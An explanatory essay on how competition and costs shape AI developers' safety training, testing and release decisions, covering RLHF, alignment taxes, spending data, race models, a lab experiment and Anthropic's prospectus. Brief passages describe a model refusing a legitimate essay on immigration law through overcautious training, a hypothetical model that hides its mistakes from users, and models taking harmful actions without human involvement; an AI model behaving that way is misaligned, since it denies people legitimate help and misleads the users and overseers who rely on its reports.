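# Economic pressure on AI developers: what safety training and testing cost, and how the cost affects release decisions

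## How a model is made safe before release, and what that costs

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that produces text and increasingly carries out tasks such as programming. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop similar models and compete to sell access to them. Before releasing a new model, a company uses computing power, paid human judgement and staff time to make it less likely to produce abusive text, dangerous instructions or other harmful output, and then to test how well that worked. Economic pressure here means the effect of revenue, costs and competitors on how much of this work the company does and how long it waits before releasing the model.

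### From pretraining to release

Development starts with pretraining, traditionally the largest stage. The model predicts each next fragment of text from the text before it, and a training algorithm improves the predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A pretrained model is awkward to use because it continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely. It may respond to a question with another question, and it will probably continue an abusive forum thread with more abuse.

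Post-training is all the training that comes after a model's initial training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as written examples of good replies. Much of post-training aims to make the model more useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or write code that runs. Safety fine-tuning is the part meant to reduce harmful output. It uses largely the same methods as the rest, so its cost is hard to calculate separately.

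Safety testing comes next. Internal testers, who work for the developer, look for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a pathogen), harmful behaviour, and safeguards that a cleverly worded request can bypass. External evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, often do the same. Each group's testing period is the time it has with the model before release. The developer reports the results in a document called a system card.

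The company then has to decide whether to release the model, delay it, add safeguards or hold it back. Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which test results should lead to each decision. Anthropic (2026) calls its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "voluntary". The company can rewrite the policy, and it put three new versions into effect between late April and early July 2026.

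Some safeguards run only after release. Developers screen for misuse with separate models called classifiers, and they keep testing these against jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get past them. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has also built an automated system to find them, and in October 2026 it said it had met its goal of matching what the hundreds of bounty participants could collectively find. These safeguards cost money for as long as the model is on sale, and enforcement can also reduce revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, cites Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share at stake in safety enforcement is presumably smaller, since not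 every breach of commercial terms is a safety matter.

In practice the stages overlap. A developer can return a model to post-training after a bad test result, and a developer that wants more time for safety can take it before pretraining begins.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety fine-tuning requires a way to identify harmful replies, and nobody has written a precise rule for doing so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the two models have the same architecture and differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data.

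Suppose a developer wants its model to give fewer toxic replies. A user complains about noisy neighbours and mentions that the neighbours are immigrants. The model produces two candidate replies. Reply A agrees with the user and uses an ethnic slur, while reply B suggests talking to the neighbours, then to the landlord.

First, a paid person compares two replies and picks the better one, and the developer collects many such choices. Picking the better of two replies is far easier than writing a good one from scratch, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason such data works so well. The judgement is only relative, so if both replies are rude, the person picks the less rude one, and the model can still learn from the choice.

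In the second step, the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers reply B to reply A at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is B's score minus A's. If B scores 2 points more than A, the formula gives an 88 percent chance that a person picks B. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. After enough comparisons, it gives low scores to replies with slurs, including replies that no person has read.

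In the third step, the language model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves further from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

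The method can also make a model too cautious. If the people comparing answers mark down anything that touches on immigration, the reward model will score refusals higher, and the finished model may refuse to help a student with an essay on immigration law.

Lambert reports that the comparisons used in RLHF work best when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer cannot buy one set and use it indefinitely. A single set serves several purposes, because the person may have picked a reply for being safer, clearer or more accurate. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a paid person, judges the replies. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public.

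### Three kinds of cost

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer. The definition by markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, includes extra development time and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from nothing, in which case a developer has no reason to release the unsafe version, to the loss of all the system's usefulness. Real cases fall somewhere between. The entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, a related site, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax: finding the will to accept it, or doing research to reduce it.

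In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, divided the alignment tax into money, lost capability or usefulness, and time.

Making a model safe requires paying for computing, researchers, people who compare the model's outputs, and the software that connects these parts. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, and a model ten times larger would have needed about the same effort. The percentage should therefore fall as models grow, unless developers choose to do more safety work. Leike thought they would, since a more expensive model justifies a bigger safety team.

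Lost capability is harder to measure. The traditional approach is to run standard tests before and after safety fine-tuning and see how far the scores drop. Leike proposed measuring instead how much extra computing the safer model needs, when in use, to match the old score. If it has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100 percent. In another of Leike's examples, the model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and he put the tax at 40 percent. A reader commenting under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrected this to 30 percent, because a tenth of the tasks at four times the computing plus nine tenths at the normal amount comes to 130 percent of the original computing.

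The measure is useful because it expresses lost capability in money, but it only works where extra attempts help. The student with the immigration essay gains nothing from a second attempt that ends in the same refusal. The tax can also be negative. Leike noted that fine-tuning for safety sometimes raised scores on standard tests.

Time is the hardest requirement to reduce by spending more money. Leike listed seven steps in training InstructGPT and similar models: collecting prompts, collecting example replies, fine-tuning on them, collecting comparisons, training the reward model, reinforcement learning, and a final round of human evaluation. Each step depends on the one before, and most need some repetition and debugging. OpenAI took about nine months to complete the whole sequence for GPT-3. By the end of 2022, it could produce a pretty good model in three months because it could reuse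 code and data. Leike did not expect this speedup to last, since more capable models would eventually need new methods.

Buying the human data also takes time. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth roughly $500,000, the comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

A single decision can delay a model and also cost money. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees onto projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The financial cost includes their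 wages and the value of whatever they would otherwise have built.

### Where a developer's money goes

AI companies publish little about their spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, pieced together a breakdown for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The breakdowns cover different periods, so the percentages are easier to compare than the amounts.

| Millions of US dollars (share of total) | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
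|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | not separated | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese figures come from documents that both firms had to publish when they listed on the stock market. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports. It added the company's projected revenue for the year, $4.5 billion, to its projected loss, $5.2 billion, to get total costs of $9.7 billion. It counted reported training costs of $4.1 billion as research computing and calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin. The $2.9 billion for staff is the remainder, so it also includes rent, marketing and any other costs.

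Anthropic's later stock market prospectus points to a higher total. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that in 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and made an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Deutscher's (2026) *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* gives the same figure for the loss. The revenue and loss together imply costs of more than $12 billion, with computing at a little under 60 percent of the total, compared with 70 percent in Epoch AI's estimate. Both shares are consistent with the main finding of Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, that these firms spend more on computing than on everything else combined. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has since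 grown quickly, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models the company released. The rest went on experiments, producing artificial training data and basic research.

None of these categories isolates safety spending. Safety fine-tuning runs, and experiments with new ways of doing them, count as research computing. Internal testers' salaries count as staff costs, and classifiers that screen customers' requests add to the computing used to serve those customers. Outsiders therefore can't work out a firm's safety budget from these accounts, and they wouldn't see any change if the firm halved or doubled its safety work. The accounts do give a sense of scale. Lambert's $500,000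 contract would be about 0.005 percent of Anthropic's estimated costs for 2025. It would be about 0.16 percent of MiniMax's spending over nine months, which is still small but some thirty times larger as a share.

### Two views of the pressure

Some argue that competition makes firms cut safety work, because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals that spend less on it, refuse fewer requests or release sooner. Others argue that safety work is cheap compared with the rest of development, or that it pays for itself because customers prefer a model that behaves well.

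Both could be right about different costs. If computing and human labour turn out to be minor expenses, the case for worry depends on time and the model's lost usefulness, and the money a firm loses by delaying a month while its rivals keep releasing matters a great deal. Outsiders can partly check some of the disputed facts, such as whether internal testers and external evaluators now get less time, and what firms did when a safety concern threatened revenue. The hardest question is how to remedy the problem. A firm willing to take longer if its rivals did the same needs a rule that binds them all, and it is unclear whether such a rule would protect testing time in practice.

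## The view that competition makes firms cut safety work

If a company delays a model that is ready to sell so that its internal testers can have another month, it pays for more wages and computing and loses sales. If the testing prevents a serious accident, much of the benefit goes to people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Meanwhile, a rival may release its own model and win customers who never come back. Even managers who care about safety can decide to release now, reasoning that if they wait, a less careful rival will determine how quickly models are released and the public will face the same danger anyway.

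Every firm in the market could prefer that all of them take the extra month of safety work, and each could still skip it for fear that the others will skip it too. The argument therefore doesn't assume that anyone is callous.

Many AI safety researchers hold this view. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), says that racing pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately, and that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. Company leaders have described the same pressure. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz. In September 2026 he argued for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of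 Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. It also notes critics' reply that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms, which is a reason not to take the leaders' statements entirely at face value.

Some former employees go further and say their own employer gave in to competitive pressure. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former safety lead, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. People who resign over a dispute know a lot about it, but their accounts may be one-sided because they lost the argument.

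For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage. It tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The average fell to 7 percent when they assumed that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, though each expert had to imagine what those would be.

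The experts also thought that users and the public were the most exposed to nearly every risk, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. This supports the argument's claim about who bears the harm. The probabilities are harder to use because they cover states as well as firms, and a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. They also don't measure how much testing a particular firm skips because of a rival.

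### A race with one winner

Race models, in which competitors trade safety against speed, express this argument mathematically. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, because its score is c − s and the highest score wins. When µ is low, the teams differ little in capability, so a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

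The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if another team wins and its AI works. The number e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, since who wins matters only if there is no disaster. The expected gain is x × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely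 by x, for an expected loss of x/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If µ and e are both 0.8 and two firms both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If one firm then cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 72 percent and its expected payoff rises to 0.63, even though a fifth of its wins would end in disaster. The other firm's expected payoff falls to 0.40, so it has a reason to cut safety too.

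In equilibrium both firms choose a safety level of 0.8/(0.8 × 2) = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, so neither has gained an advantage, but the chance of disaster is now 50 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the payoff in this kind of race as the chance of avoiding disaster times 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, half of what each firm would get if both were completely safe.

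The table changes one feature of this example at a time, keeping µ at 0.8.

| Firms | Hostility (e) | What each firm knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | Nobody's capability | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | Nobody's capability | 67% |
| 5 | 0.8 | Nobody's capability | 80% |
| 2 | 1.0 | Nobody's capability | 60% |
| 2 | 0.4 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | Its own capability | 70% |
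| 2 | 0.8 | Both firms' capabilities | 67% |

More rivals raise the risk because each firm is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Greater hostility between firms also raises the risk because it makes each firm care more about beating the others.

Whether firms know each other's capability also affects safety, though less obviously. A firm that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level proportional to it, which in this example is its capability divided by 1.8. A weak firm with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.11, and even the strongest possible firm chooses only 0.44. If both capabilities are public, the stronger firm always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, which is 0.8 here. A firm that leads by 0.4 can choose a safety level of 0.5, but one that leads by 0.1 has to lower its level to 0.125 to be sure of winning.

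However, adding firms can make the race safer when firms know only their own capability and µ is high. This is because only weak firms then take large risks, and a weak firm is unlikely to win against many rivals.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages don't estimate the actual chance of a disaster. But the example shows that even if all firms prefer safety, they can end up with much less of it than any of them wanted.

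### Races with many rounds

AI companies release one model after another and can react to what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race in which each firm develops either safely or unsafely at every step. A safe firm pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm avoids the cost and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but it may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. Firms earn some revenue at each step, and the first to finish gets a large prize. Some firms are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. More profitable strategies spread as firms imitate them.

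When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on the risk that an unsafe firm suffers a setback and loses everything. Two unsafe firms finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn the prize at 1.5 times the rate, and a one-in-three risk of losing everything exactly cancels that advantage. If the risk is below 33 percent, firms do better on average when they are all unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. If it is above 78 percent, they do better when they are all safe, and safe development spreads. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development spreads even though firms would do better if they were all safe. This middle range widens as more firms join the race, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one unsafe firm, which then wins.

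Both thresholds depend only on how much faster an unsafe firm moves, not on how much money safety costs. In a short race for a big prize, the model therefore gives reason to worry about the time safety work takes, but hardly any reason to worry about its price.

"Better on average" here means better for the competing firms. If the calculation included harm to the public, unsafe development would look better in a narrower range of cases. When the finish is far away, revenue from each step matters more than the prize, and the safe strategies usually come to dominate.

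### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies. Some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, which left 338 people and 2,888 decisions in the main analysis.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100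 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner could also lose all their earnings from the game. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent to choose Safe more often than players who faced 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent.

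The rules of the game may explain why the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved so similarly. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice. In a nine-round game, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The player would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe and tying.

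The researchers also looked for patterns they had not predicted. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.64, which makes the odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. The type of statistical model that the researchers had originally registered gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high. This falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That model allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play from the start, so part of the apparent reaction to the opponent may be a difference between pairs.

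The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

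Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of Unsafe's higher payoff in every round. A version in which people played alone for the same payoffs would help separate the two. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes the argument about AI companies worrying.

Two strangers playing for a few pounds are also in a very different position from a company with lawyers, investors and published safety commitments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to language models, which played more extreme strategies than people did, so the results depend on who is playing. The experiment makes it more plausible that one firm's corner-cutting encourages another's, but it can't show how large that effect is among AI developers.

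### How standards slip without a decision to lower them

In a race model, a firm compares the options and chooses to be less safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can become less safe without making that choice, through a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In this process, people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the new norm.

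The idea comes from Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle. For years, engineers had seen damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. NASA had already delayed the launch several times when, on the evening before it in January 1986, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then engineers were expected to prove that it was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

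Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are drifting in the same way. For example, internal testers might find that a model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. If the company tolerates this and releases the model, and no disaster follows, a tester who objects to the same flaw in the next model has to explain why it matters now when it didn't before. But the good record comes from a weaker model. The next one is more capable and customers trust it with more important work, so the same flaw can do more damage.

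This kind of drift is harder to stop without independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 because designing a new aircraft would have been slower and more expensive. The modified plane needed software that could push its nose down, and Boeing let that software rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US regulator. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a sensor gave the software wrong data. AI developers are in a similar position when they write their own safety frameworks and judge their own compliance.

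Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, sees a related pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, where review bodies stay in place but lose the power to change a release. The study relies on public documents and reports, which contain little information about how often reviewers prevailed in private.

The historical cases have a similar weakness. Investigators study organisations closely after a disaster, but nobody writes an official report on a company that got used to a flaw that turned out to be harmless. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in failure. A long record of safe use is also evidence of safety, and a company can be right to relax a rule because of it. Relaxing a rule is worrying when the company has learned nothing new about the risk, or when it applies one model's record to a much more capable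 model.

The *Challenger* case also complicates the link to competition, because NASA was a public agency under pressure from its own launch schedule. A company with no rivals could drift in the same way if it had promised investors a release date.

### Which assumptions carry the result

This argument is strongest when the winner takes most of the rewards. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race to a single powerful AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models at the same time, and a firm that comes second this month can still earn a great deal. In the two-firm example, revenue for second place has the same effect as lower hostility, and lowering hostility (e) from 0.8 to 0.4 restored complete safety. The single-race assumption becomes more realistic if firms believe that a lead will soon be permanent, for example because the leader's AI will speed up its own research.

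The view also depends on safety work slowing the firm down. In the same example, if µ doubles to 1.6, skimping on safety helps so little that both firms choose complete safety. A firm that can buy more computing or hire more people to do safety work in parallel spends more money but doesn't fall behind. If testing has to wait until the AI model is finished, the delay is unavoidable and the race model fits much better.

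Whether firms race also depends on the risk to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the firms' AI gets ahead of it, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can hold back without a government requiring it.

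In a simplified version with a constant risk, suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and that safety research advances at half the speed the firms are capable of. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers their profit growth by about 5 percentage points. Both firms are better off holding back if racing carries more than about a 5 percent chance each year of putting them out of business. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, also disputes that label and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the danger.

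This restraint only applies to harms that would hurt the firm itself. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. Such firms would have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that shut down the whole industry, but very little reason to prevent scattered harm that nobody could trace to a particular model.

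Armstrong and colleagues find that firms take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because the two models treat timing differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each firm chooses its safety level once, and knowing that a rival is close is a reason to choose a lower one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously, so a firm that speeds up gains little because its rival immediately does the same. If the firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a real lead before its rival responds. AI companies release products repeatedly and keep their most recent work secret, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation on this point.

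Competition may keep firms racing even when they expect the race to end badly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if AGI is built. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies a similar idea to the United States and China. Investors facing great uncertainty normally do better to wait, but the fear that a rival will get there first can outweigh the benefit of waiting.

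Competition is only part of the reason firms rush, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: firms prefer to profit sooner, they ignore some of the danger they create for others, and they want to beat their rivals. A monopoly would have no rivals to beat, but it would still want its revenue early and would have no more reason than a competitive firm to count the harm to the public.

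These models also include little about customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits depend only on how capable its AI is compared with its rival's. Han and colleagues' model comes closer to including customers, since a firm whose unsafe work is discovered can lose its revenue for that step. None of the race models described here has buyers who pay more for an AI because it behaves well. If there are enough such buyers, a firm that cuts safety work could lose sales to a more careful rival.

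## The view that safety work pays for itself

The opposing view is that developers recover the cost of safety work through sales. A bank that puts a model on its website doesn't want it to insult people, invent interest rates or help a fraudster get into someone's account. If one developer's model does these things less often, the bank has a reason to choose it and perhaps to pay more for it.

On this view, much of the work would be worth doing even if nobody cared about safety. Training that teaches a model to avoid slurs and give constructive advice also teaches it to answer the question. People who compared outputs preferred those of a small InstructGPT model, which had this kind of training, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Skipping the work can also be expensive, because a developer whose model causes a scandal may lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke regulation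 that costs far more than another round of testing.

Adding customers who prefer safer AI models to Armstrong and colleagues' race model lowers the chance of disaster. In the earlier example with two firms, a firm's score was its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the chance of disaster was 50 percent. If a safer AI model attracts enough extra customers to make up half of what the firm loses by being careful, the score becomes c − 0.5s, and cutting safety improves the firm's chance of winning by only half as much as before. The equilibrium safety level then doubles from 0.5 to 1, meaning both firms choose complete safety. If customers make up only a quarter of the loss, the chance of disaster falls to 33 percent. Customers can therefore change what firms do without making up the whole loss, provided they can tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one.

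### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders built a company around this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes their aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He calls the result they hope for a "race to the top". The argument depends on Anthropic selling well, because rivals have little reason to copy a careful company that fails commercially.

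Developers have copied one another's safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. Customers may have had little influence on this, though, because governments were asking for such policies at the time.

Amodei writes that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom, and he proposes three steps for slowing AI development to a safer pace. The first is to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and it is the only step Anthropic commits to taking on its own. The other two require agreement among companies and then among governments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but won't slow down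 unless the rest of the industry does. So even Amodei, the best-known advocate of competing on safety, expects competition to reward only some precautions.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. It is more reliable than advertising because investors can sue over false statements in it, but its purpose is still to sell shares.

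Anthropic tells investors on the first pages of its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect most of the board. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, and according to Mowshowitz they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This makes it hard for outside shareholders to force cuts in safety work. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't determine how much weight safety gets, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for it.

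Anthropic also uses safety as a selling point. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company says businesses choose its model, Claude, because it is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. Anthropic counts 11,900 customers with spending above $100,000. But it also tells investors that its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so some customers may have chosen Claude for its price. The reasons it gives for customers to hold back are mostly everyday ones, such as confident wrong answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models that customers' work depends on.

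*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk warnings take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic tells investors that criminals could use its models to write malware or attack infrastructure, and that the models could take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors. That is normal for a prospectus, which exists to inform investors.

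One of the more concrete threats to sales in the prospectus comes from Anthropic's refusal to drop a restriction that kept the US military from using its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that other customers may delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also lists business disruption as a possible effect.

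The same refusal attracted other customers. It helped cause a jump in usage that briefly made Claude the top app in Apple's US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Spencer Penn, who runs the procurement software company LightSource, argues that boards and risk committees care about a supplier's reputation and political troubles as well as its technology. If so, a cautious buyer could count the dispute for or against Anthropic. The dispute was about who may use a model and for what, so it is only indirect evidence about the market for safety training and testing.

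### What buyers reward

The most encouraging recent survey for this view is from EY (2026), a consultancy, which found senior US executives willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts in return for secure data and control over autonomous AI systems. However, EY sells advice on these matters, and executives who say they would accept these trade-offs may not do so in practice. They were also talking about slowing their own use of AI, and a company that takes six months to introduce a model carefully can still expect the developer to release the next one on time.

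What customers require before they trust a developer can also make safety work harder. According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), a developer's data retention terms can matter more to corporate finance departments than a model's test scores. Many companies want the developer to keep none of their data, but that makes misuse harder to spot, for instance when a thief uses a customer's stolen login and the only clue is an unusual pattern of requests.

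Anthropic ran into this conflict with its Fable models. Mowshowitz lists problems over data retention among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers, that keeps the data needed for monitoring in cloud storage the customer controls. The design may well satisfy both sides. But when Anthropic announced it in September, the gradual rollout was not due to start until later in the autumn. Anthropic promised eligible customers that it would keep none of their data while they waited for the new safeguard.

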